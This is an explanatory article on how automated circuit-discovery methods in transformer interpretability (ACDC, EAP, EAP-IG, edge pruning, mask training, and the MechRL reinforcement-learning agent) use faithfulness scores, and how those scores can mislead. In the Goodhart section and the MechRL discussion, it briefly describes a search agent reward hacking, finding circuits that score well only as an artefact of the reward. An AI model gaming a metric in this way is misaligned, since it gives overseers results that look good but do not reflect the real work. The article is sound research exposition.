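# Faithfulness Scores as Targets in Automated Circuit Discovery

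## Circuits, ablation and what a faithfulness score measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers often pick one behaviour of a language model, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. They found the first circuits in language models through long series of experiments by hand, but since 2023 they have increasingly used computer programs to do the searching, which is known as automated circuit discovery. To judge a circuit, they mostly use a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit, with the rest of the network disabled, reproduces the output of the full model.

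### A transformer as a graph

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network), which then processes each position separately. At the end, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next, and converts the logits into probabilities.

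Each component in a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every component takes its input from that total, so a head in layer 10 has direct access to whatever a head in layer 2 added, unless something in between has cancelled it out. If we draw the components as nodes, with an edge wherever one node's output forms part of another's input, then every earlier node has an edge to every later one. The only nodes without an edge between them are heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. Because each input is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term, which corresponds to one edge, and leave the others unchanged.

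The number of edges grows quickly with the number of layers. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model behind most of the founding work, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, adds the token input and the output logits and counts 158 nodes. Each head has three separate inputs. Its query and key determine which positions it reads from, and its value determines what it reads. A head in the top layer can receive from the embedding and from 13 components in each of the 11 layers below, which makes 144 sources for each of its three inputs, or 432 edges. The whole network has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output. The total is 32,491, the figure in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, usually a very small one.

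### The indirect object task

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They built their dataset from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. Later papers report lower accuracy. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found 92% in *MIB*, where the model generated its answer freely, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. A faithfulness score compares a circuit with the model, so the circuit should reproduce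 the model's mistakes too.

To see which components matter, an experimenter also needs prompts that lack the useful information. Wang and colleagues filled the same frames with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but leaves no repeated name and no right answer. These are called counterfactual prompts. Other versions change the right answer instead of removing it. For example, if Mary does the giving, the sentence should end with "John".

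Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its contribution to the logits with the value from a counterfactual prompt and measured how far the logit difference fell. They then looked for the earlier heads that the important ones depended on, and repeated this back through the layers. They ended with 26 of the 144 heads, sorted into seven classes. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John", so the Name Mover Heads copy the other name. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together provide a second way of detecting the repetition.

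The last two classes are Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the right answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads, which do not normally copy the answer but start to when the regular Name Movers are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They left the MLP layers intact throughout, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

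*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced a second standard task, Greater-Than. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings above 32. The counterfactual prompts change the first year's ending to 01. The circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small keeps 89.5% of the full model's probability difference, which is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones.

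### One scoring run

Suppose someone proposes a circuit of a few hundred edges for IOI. Scoring it takes three runs per prompt. The first runs the full model on the original prompt and records the output measure, here the logit difference. The second runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores the output of every node. The third goes back to the original prompt, but now assembles each node's input edge by edge. Where an edge belongs to the circuit, the receiving node gets what the sending node has just computed. Where it does not, the receiving node gets the stored counterfactual value. In their 2024 paper Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node v as

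input to v = Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ]

where the sum runs over all edges from earlier nodes u, z(u) is the output of u in the present run, z′(u) is its stored output from the counterfactual run, and i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other. With every i at 1 the result is the full model. With every i at 0 it is the same as running the model on the counterfactual prompt. For a circuit in between, the experimenter reads the logit difference at the end, averages over the dataset, and sets the average beside the full model's.

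Replacing activations in this way is called ablation. The replacement can also be zero, an average over many prompts or a trained constant. Some experiments replace whole nodes instead of edges, as Wang and colleagues did using averages. The z(u) in the formula is the value node u computes when the circuit runs, rather than its value in the full model. A head inside the circuit receives an input that is partly original and partly replaced, and in a small circuit most of the terms summed to form that input are replacements.

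Raw logit differences do not compare well across tasks, so researchers commonly put them on a common scale. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the following formula, which Mueller and colleagues took over for their benchmark and which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

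Here m is the chosen output measure, averaged over prompts, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. If the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0 and the empty circuit has one of 0.5, the denominator is 3.5. Three invented circuits score as follows.

| Run | Logit difference | f |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8 |
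| Circuit B | 4.7 | 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2 |
| Circuit C | −0.2 | −0.7 / 3.5 = −0.2 |

Circuit A recovers 80% of the distance between the empty circuit and the full model. Circuit B favours the right name more strongly than the model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference, like the Negative Name Movers. Circuit C does worse than the empty circuit. It also gives the wrong name the higher logit, but a score can be negative even when the right name has the higher logit. For example, a logit difference of 0.2 still favours "Mary" and gives f = −0.09.

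A normalised faithfulness score depends on the empty circuit's logit difference as much as on the full model's. If the ablation left the empty circuit at −2.0, because the counterfactual prompts favoured the other name, circuit A with the same 3.3 would score 5.3 / 6.0, or 0.88. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Their circuit reached 3.10 against the model's 3.56, a gap of 0.46, and they reported 87%, which is a different quantity from a normalised score of 0.87.

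Published scores can be far below 1 or far above it. Marks and colleagues analysed an 86-node circuit with a score of 0.21. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores either much lower or much higher than 1 for circuits in Pythia-70m, a small research model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit, replacing edges at the token positions that its description specifies. They found a median score well over 100% and a wide spread between individual prompts. An average can hide this spread, since a circuit that scores 1.2 on half the prompts and 0.8 on the other half averages 1.

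Whether a score of 1.2 is better than a score of 1 depends on the researcher's goal. Mueller and colleagues point out that the field uses "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help the model perform a task, and finding all the components that affect its performance, whether they help or hurt it. A higher score is better for the first goal, while a score closer to 1 is better for the second. The second goal is the one that fits the aim of describing what the model does.

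### Completeness and minimality

The full model is also a circuit, one that keeps every edge, and the formula gives it a score of exactly 1. A perfect score is therefore always possible, but the circuit that achieves it explains nothing. A circuit is only informative if it is small, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that circuits with fewer edges tend to be less faithful. Researchers therefore have to choose how much faithfulness to give up for a smaller circuit. In the 2024 paper, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

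A circuit can be small and score highly but still describe the model poorly. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary network with two identical chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit made of the first chain alone reproduces the output perfectly, but it is wrong as a description because the model runs both chains.

They add a second criterion, completeness, which requires a circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. The test removes the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model, then compares what is left. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the full model, then |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K inside C. In the example, if K is the whole first chain, removing it leaves the circuit empty, so the circuit fails. The model can still do the task with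 the second chain, so the gap is large.

Nobody can run this test in full, because the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have more than 67 million subsets, even if each head is treated as indivisible. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched greedily for the worst subsets and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The IOI circuit, the most carefully studied in the field, therefore fails the hardest version of this test. They also scored a simpler circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. It was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the full one, but random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

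Many later papers use a check that needs less computation. Marks and colleagues ablate only the circuit and compute the same f for the rest of the model, where it should be 0. This is the test above with K equal to the entire circuit. The Greater-Than circuit does well on a check of this kind. When the circuit gets counterfactual inputs and the rest of the model gets normal ones, the model's probability difference drops from 81.7% to −36.6%. But a circuit can pass this check and still fail the test for some smaller K.

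Minimality is the converse requirement, that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. Deleting one component and checking the score is not enough to test this, because in the network with two chains, deleting a node from the first changes nothing while the second is intact, even though the node is part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore check, for each node, whether there is some set K such that the node makes a large difference once K is removed. Every head in their circuit passed, in the sense that each shifted the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some shifted it by not much more.

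### From check to target

In the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues scored the whole circuit's performance only after they had identified the heads and worked out what each class does, partly by looking at which words the heads attend to and what they copy. A bad score would have counted against an explanation they already had. The check was not fully independent, because the experiments that selected the heads also relied on the logit difference and the same counterfactual names. But they did not choose the 26 heads by trying out combinations until the score was high.

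Automated discovery uses the faithfulness score as a search target. An algorithm keeps or discards edges according to their effect on the score, or an estimate of that effect, trying to keep the score high while shrinking the circuit. In Khadka's *MechRL*, the search is a reinforcement-learning agent that is rewarded for removing edges and penalized heavily if faithfulness falls below a set target. Researchers then often report the same kind of score as evidence that the finished circuit is good, and Mueller and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard that ranks discovery methods by it.

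GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number of ways to choose 325 of them, about 1%, has more than 780 digits. An analyst working by hand tests a few hypotheses, each with some independent reason behind it, whereas an automated search selects edges only by their effect on the score. If some 325-edge subsets give the right output under ablation by a route the full model does not take, the score does not distinguish them from subsets that follow the model's own route.

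Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people start to optimise for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart for the law. For faithfulness scores, it raises the question of whether a circuit can score well without being what the model uses. This already happens in a mild form in the network with two chains, where half of the mechanism gets a full score. A worse case would be a circuit that works only because of the replaced inputs around it. Khadka treats this possibility as a form of reward hacking, in which a circuit with high faithfulness is an artefact of the reward, and adds separate checks for it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a version of the question that an experiment can settle, which is whether the worse of two equal-sized circuits at reproducing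 the model's behaviour can get the higher score.

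## How search algorithms use the score to choose a circuit

An automated search starts with the model represented as a graph, a set of prompts with their counterfactuals, and a measure of how far a circuit's output is from the full model's. It returns a list of edges. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so every algorithm takes a shortcut. One family removes edges one at a time and measures the output after each removal. Another estimates each edge's importance from gradients, without running any candidate circuit. A third trains the decisions to keep or drop each edge together, to minimise the distance from the full model's output.

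### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backwards search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), compares outputs by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. ACDC begins with the full model and moves from the output towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn and does the following:

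1. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the counterfactual prompt.
2. Run the network, leaving all earlier removals in place, and compute the KL divergence from the full model.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

With G for the full model and H for the circuit so far, ACDC drops an edge e when

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

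The remaining edges form the circuit. The user sets only the threshold τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0009 would all pass a threshold of 0.001, and together they would raise it by 0.9. Researchers therefore usually run ACDC at several thresholds and choose among the results. Khadka, for example, tried three and kept the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness score of 0.9, thus using the score both to guide the removals and to choose the final circuit.

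ACDC did well on the Greater-Than task. It kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But each test requires a new run of the network, and in Khadka's experiments ACDC needed between about 3,400 and 20,000 runs per task.

The order of the tests also matters, because ACDC runs each test with the earlier removals in place and never restores an edge. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. They treat this order as a setting the user can change, and they report one case where it affected the result.

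ACDC can also miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on IOI with logit difference as the measure, it did not recover the Negative Name Mover Heads, because removing them raises the logit difference, which looks like an improvement. Even with KL divergence, which penalises a change in either direction, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

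### Estimating every edge from gradients

A gradient is a slope: it gives the rate at which the output changes when some number inside the network changes slightly. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes the gradients for all those numbers in a single backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, uses them to estimate what ACDC measures. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

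score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂L/∂(input to v)

Here z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the original and counterfactual prompts. L is a loss, such as the negated logit difference, and its gradient comes from the full model's run on the original prompt. Multiplying the change in output by the gradient gives a first-order (linear) estimate of how much the loss would rise if that edge alone carried z′(u) instead of z(u). Scoring every edge in the network takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The user then picks a size n and, in the simplest version, keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores.

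EAP optimizes the faithfulness score only indirectly, because it estimates the effect of removing each edge alone from an otherwise intact model, while the faithfulness score measures the effect of removing nearly all the edges at once.

The straight-line estimate also fails where a component has saturated, meaning its output no longer changes with its input. Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the receiving component adds four times this value to the logit difference, up to a maximum of 4. Replacing the original value with the counterfactual one lowers the logit difference by 4. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero and leaves it out.

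Hanna and colleagues proposed a remedy in their 2024 paper, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over a path between the two prompts. There is no sentence halfway between two sentences, but each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding, and it is possible to blend those. If e and e′ are the embeddings of the original and the counterfactual prompt, the score is

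score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂(input to v), with gradients taken at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for k = 1, …, m

In the example, if the edge's value changes linearly with the blend, the slope is 4 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest. The average is 4/3, and multiplying by the change of 3 gives the correct answer, 4. A small m makes the estimate less accurate. With the five steps that Hanna and colleagues use, only one of the five points lies below the ceiling, so the estimate is 2.4, which is still large enough to mark the edge as important.

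Averaging over the blended prompts also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss, because the gradients on those prompts are not zero. Plain EAP computes gradients only on the original prompt with nothing replaced. There, the model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the minimum, so every gradient is zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. As a reference they also built circuits from activation patching scores, which come from actually replacing each edge in an intact model and are the quantity that both gradient methods estimate. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks, but the size of the gap varied a lot:

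- On Greater-Than it was about 0.1 for small circuits. On naming the country for a given capital it was 0.2 or more at every size.
- On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP undervalued the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which this task cannot do without. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edge in the circuit, and once Hanna and colleagues had deleted such dead ends, nothing remained of the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.
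- On IOI with the logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while activation patching soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG with KL divergence did not have this problem.

The sixth task in the comparison, hypernymy, asks for a category, as in "diamonds, and other", which should continue with "gems". At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, while EAP got only halfway to full faithfulness. Circuits chosen using real activation patching scores also fell short of full faithfulness, even though EAP-IG only estimates those scores. Hanna and colleagues take this as a reason for caution, since the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well by leaving out important heads that work against the right answer.

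It is unclear why EAP-IG does better. Its estimates correlated better with the activation patching scores than EAP's did, with a coefficient above 0.8 on every task, but they were not consistently closer to those scores. Over all edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with the activation patching ranking. EAP-IG's ranking agreed better only among the top 50 or so edges, which matter most in a small circuit. Khadka cites this analysis as showing only a weak correlation between EAP-IG scores and causal effects, which fits the rankings but not the coefficients.

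Before this comparison, the main evidence for EAP was the finding in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) that it recovers most of the nodes in circuits people had identified by hand. The subject–verb result shows that a circuit can have many of the right nodes and still fail because it lacks one essential edge.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. They measured overlap as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap predicted performance on the other tasks well at the extremes. For example, circuits with almost no nodes in common did not work on each other's tasks. In the middle range, overlap predicted little. The capital–country and hypernymy circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the capital–country task, but the capital–country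 circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is symmetrical, so it cannot capture this difference, which probably arises because the hypernymy circuit is much larger. Hanna and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure faithfulness directly. This was a reasonable response to EAP's failures, but it also made the faithfulness score more important.

### Training all the edges together

The most direct approach is to make the faithfulness score the training objective. In the scoring run described earlier, the value i for each edge was either 1 or 0. If i can also take values in between, the receiving node gets a mixture, for example 70% of the original value and 30% of the counterfactual one. The output then changes smoothly with each i, and gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust all of them at once. The full list of these values is called a mask. The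 model's own weights stay fixed, and training minimises a loss of the form

loss = distance from the full model + λ · (number of edges kept)

The distance is usually the KL divergence, and λ sets the penalty for each edge. At the end, the algorithm rounds every value to 0 or 1.

The approach comes from subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021). They masked individual weights to test whether some part of a model could perform a linguistic task. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to find circuits so they could compare it with ACDC. They masked components such as attention heads instead of weights, trained on KL divergence, and used counterfactual activations instead of zeros.

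Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on reset networks, which no longer have the trained model's ability to do the task, so a good method should find no circuit there. All the methods reached a much lower divergence on the trained network. But subnetwork probing also lowered the divergence on the reset networks, clearly with zero ablation and to some extent with counterfactual activations. They took this as a sign that subnetwork probing is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

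Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, moved the mask from nodes to edges. Instead of a fixed price per edge, their loss has a term that pulls the circuit towards a target size, and the target shrinks as training goes on. Edge masks alone tended to stall while the circuit was still large, so they added a mask for each node, which can switch off all of its outgoing edges together. They also kept the prompts for testing separate from those for searching, which earlier work had not done. On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, they compared circuits that each kept about 3.4% of the edges:

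| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69. More prompts did not help EAP, so its problem is the approximation, not a shortage of data. On the simpler version of IOI, which uses a single template, the three methods performed much more similarly.

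Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 small, on logic puzzles such as "(not False) and True". Their circuit for prompts with instructions had 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges and answered 79.25% of the puzzles correctly, against 82% for the full model. These accuracies are close, but the circuit and the model gave the same answer on only 90% of the puzzles, so the circuit solved some puzzles that the model got wrong.

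Training with fractional masks can get stuck with many edges half on. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) addresses this with Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). For each edge, UGS keeps an estimate θ of the probability that the edge belongs in the best circuit. At every training step it draws the edge's mask value at random, fractional with probability θ(1 − θ) and otherwise fully on or fully off. An edge gets a fractional value 25% of the time when θ = 0.5, but only 9% of the time when θ = 0.9. The fractional draws supply the gradients that update θ. As θ approaches 0 or 1, the edge is nearly always in the state it will have in the finished circuit.

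With counterfactual activations as replacements, UGS found an IOI circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220. This circuit had 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence, and its divergence was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size. Li and Janson found the same pattern on Greater-Than and with other kinds of replacement. Mask training can also fit the replacement values at the same time as the mask, which is not practical with ACDC or EAP because the best values depend on which edges are in the circuit.

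### Redundancy and cancellation

A small invented network shows why these methods can disagree. Four edges, A to D, each carry the value 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, and the output is

logit difference = 3 · min(A + B, 1) + 2C − 2D

A and B are redundant, since either one is enough to produce the full 3. C and D cancel each other out.

| Edges kept | Logit difference |
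|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (full model) | 3 |
| B, C, D | 3 |
| A, C, D | 3 |
| A, B, D | 1 |
| A, B, C | 5 |
| C, D | 0 |
| A | 3 |
| None | 0 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so each gets an importance of 0. Removing either C or D alone shifts the output by 2. A method that scores edges one at a time and keeps the top two, such as EAP, will choose C and D, and that circuit has a logit difference of 0, the same as keeping no edges. EAP-IG partly corrects this because blending the prompts changes A and B together. Over the whole path, it gives each of them a score of 1.5, which adds up to their true joint effect of 3, but C and D still rank higher with 2 each.

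ACDC tests A and removes it because the output doesn't change. With A gone, removing B would reduce the output from 3 to 0, so ACDC keeps B. It also keeps C and D, because removing either one moves the output away from the full model's. The resulting circuit of B, C and D has a perfect score. If ACDC had tested B before A, it would have kept A instead of B.

Training the mask on all four edges produces a smaller circuit. Edge A alone matches the full model's output exactly, and so does edge B alone. Each extra edge adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the circuit keeps only one of them. That one-edge circuit has a perfect score, but it fails the completeness test, like the single chain in Wang and colleagues' example, and leaves out both cancelling edges.

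GPT-2 small's IOI circuit contains both redundancy, in the Backup Name Movers, and cancellation, in the Negative Name Movers. Bhaskar and colleagues criticise EAP for ignoring how edges affect one another, and their results support this criticism. But a search that accounts for these effects can also use them to reduce the number of edges. When a trained mask matches the model with half as many edges as ACDC, the missing edges may be ones the model did not need, or they may be the redundant and cancelling parts of its mechanism. KL divergence does not distinguish the two cases. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit with perfect faithfulness can still misrepresent the full model's computation.

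### Gradients that allow for interactions

More recent work tries to keep the speed of EAP while correcting for interactions. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found redundancy inside attention. An attention head gives each position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first position moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the head's output is still 1. The output changes only when both are suppressed. Edin and colleagues prove that in such cases the gradient is close to zero at the positions that matter most. They compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers each fire a fatal shot. Stopping either one would not have saved the prisoner, so testing one soldier at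 a time would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) leaves the forward pass unchanged and makes three changes to the backward pass. One computes the attention gradients as if the head had spread its attention more evenly, which approximates the effect of suppressing several positions at once. Another holds constant the factor that rescales each layer's input, because this rescaling would otherwise amplify the remaining components when one is removed.

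The last change corrects double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if the input is 3 and the two quantities are 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero reduces it by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so multiplying it by the input gives an estimate of 120 × 3 = 360, twice the true change. GIM therefore halves the gradient.

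*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies relevance patching (RelP) to individual neurons in the MLP layers. RelP uses the same halving and also holds the rescaling constant, but it goes further by treating the attention weights as constants. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP came close to perfect faithfulness. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

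Edin and colleagues object to fixing the attention weights because it discards information about what determines where the model attends. In the IOI circuit, for example, S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, and their scores would omit this effect if the attention weights were fixed. This matters less for a task like subject–verb agreement if the important neurons act mainly through what they write to the residual stream. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which adds information about how the slopes change.

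### Learning how to search

All these methods start afresh on each task. Khadka's *MechRL* trains one reinforcement-learning agent on twelve tasks and then applies it to new ones. EAP-IG first narrows GPT-2 small's edges down to 3,000 candidates. At each step the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one node, or stop. After each removal the network runs once to measure the faithfulness score, here 1 − KL/KL(empty circuit). The agent's reward is the change in

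Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, t − f)

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is the score and t is a target slightly below what the full candidate set achieves. To take invented weights, let w be 1 and λ be 10. Removing 30 edges then earns 0.01, while letting f fall 0.01 below the target costs 0.1, as much as 300 edges are worth. Above the target, extra faithfulness earns nothing, so the agent gains only by making the circuit smaller.

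Between 30% and 50% of the edges the agent kept would not have been in a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score alone. On nine of ten tasks, the agent's circuit was at least as faithful as the one chosen by score. Khadka also compared the agent with ACDC and with a greedy selection from EAP-IG scores, aiming for a faithfulness score of at least 0.9. The table gives the number of edges for four of the tasks, with the faithfulness score in brackets. For the last two, the agent had some extra training on the task.

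| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten tasks, though it never reached a score of 0.9 on the capitals task. The agent needed about 2,500 runs per task, fewer than ACDC, but training it first took roughly 600,000 runs. Khadka presents the agent as evidence that an agent can learn to search, and does not claim it is the best way to find a circuit.

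For IOI, the three methods returned circuits that differ in size by a factor of five, but all of them pass the 0.9 faithfulness threshold, so the threshold doesn't distinguish between them. Khadka had the same problem when comparing the trained agent with one that started from scratch. Both agents reached the target within a few dozen rounds of training, because almost any large enough subset of the 3,000 candidates is faithful. The agents differed only in the size of their circuits.

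## What replaces the removed activations

When experimenters remove a node or an edge, they must replace its activation with some other value. The scoring run described earlier used values from a counterfactual prompt, but researchers also use zeros, averages and noise. The same circuit can score well above 100% with one replacement method and far below 100% with another.

### Zeros, averages and other prompts

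*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when language models are trained to reason, splits a head's output into two parts:

output on prompt x = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is its output on x minus that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ. Resample ablation also keeps μ, but replaces δ(x) with another prompt's δ.

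Suppose a hypothetical attention head outputs a single number, which is 12 when the right answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John". If the two answers are equally common, the mean output μ is 10, and the deviation δ from that mean is 2 for "Mary" and −2 for "John".

| Replacement | Value inserted on a "Mary" prompt | Average squared change, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 104 |
| Mean | 10 | 4 |
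| Resample | 8 or 12 | 8 |

Zero ablation changes the output most, and nearly all of the change has nothing to do with the names. Wang and colleagues raised this objection, and they also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, and later nodes may rely on the head's average output as a constant term in their input.

Mean ablation makes the smallest change, but this head never produces the value it inserts, 10. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 method for testing explanations of circuits, uses resampling for this reason. Redwood argues in the appendix that zero and mean ablation take a model off distribution, into internal states that do not arise on ordinary prompts, "in an unprincipled manner". Resampling always inserts a value that the head does produce, but that value comes from a different prompt, so it can conflict with what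 the rest of the network has computed from the current one. Geng and colleagues point out that such a value can disrupt the circuit even if it is natural in its own prompt.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts later nodes into a state that no training text would have produced. To find out how much each contributes, they ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers one at a time on IOI, comparing zeros, averages and random resampling with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from the other replacements must come from spoofing.

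For the median component, zero ablation did about 9 times as much damage as the trained constant, random resampling nearly 6 times, and mean ablation 3 times. By this measure, almost 90% of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement. Mean ablation did less damage than random resampling, probably because an average over many names does not point to any particular wrong name.

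A mean also depends on which prompts are averaged, because it preserves anything constant across them. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name counterfactual prompts rather than over IOI sentences, because IOI sentences all repeat a name and the average would have kept that information. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. After this kind of ablation, a Name Mover Head's output still encodes that it is supplying a name, but not which name.

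This makes mean ablation less destructive than zero ablation. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that mean ablation tended to give more faithful circuits on Greater-Than and on Docstring, a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. On IOI the two were about equal. But an average can leave too much in place. *Thinking Sparks!* chose zero ablation after finding that the averages it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats the results only as evidence that the model needs those heads, where need is tested by removing them completely.

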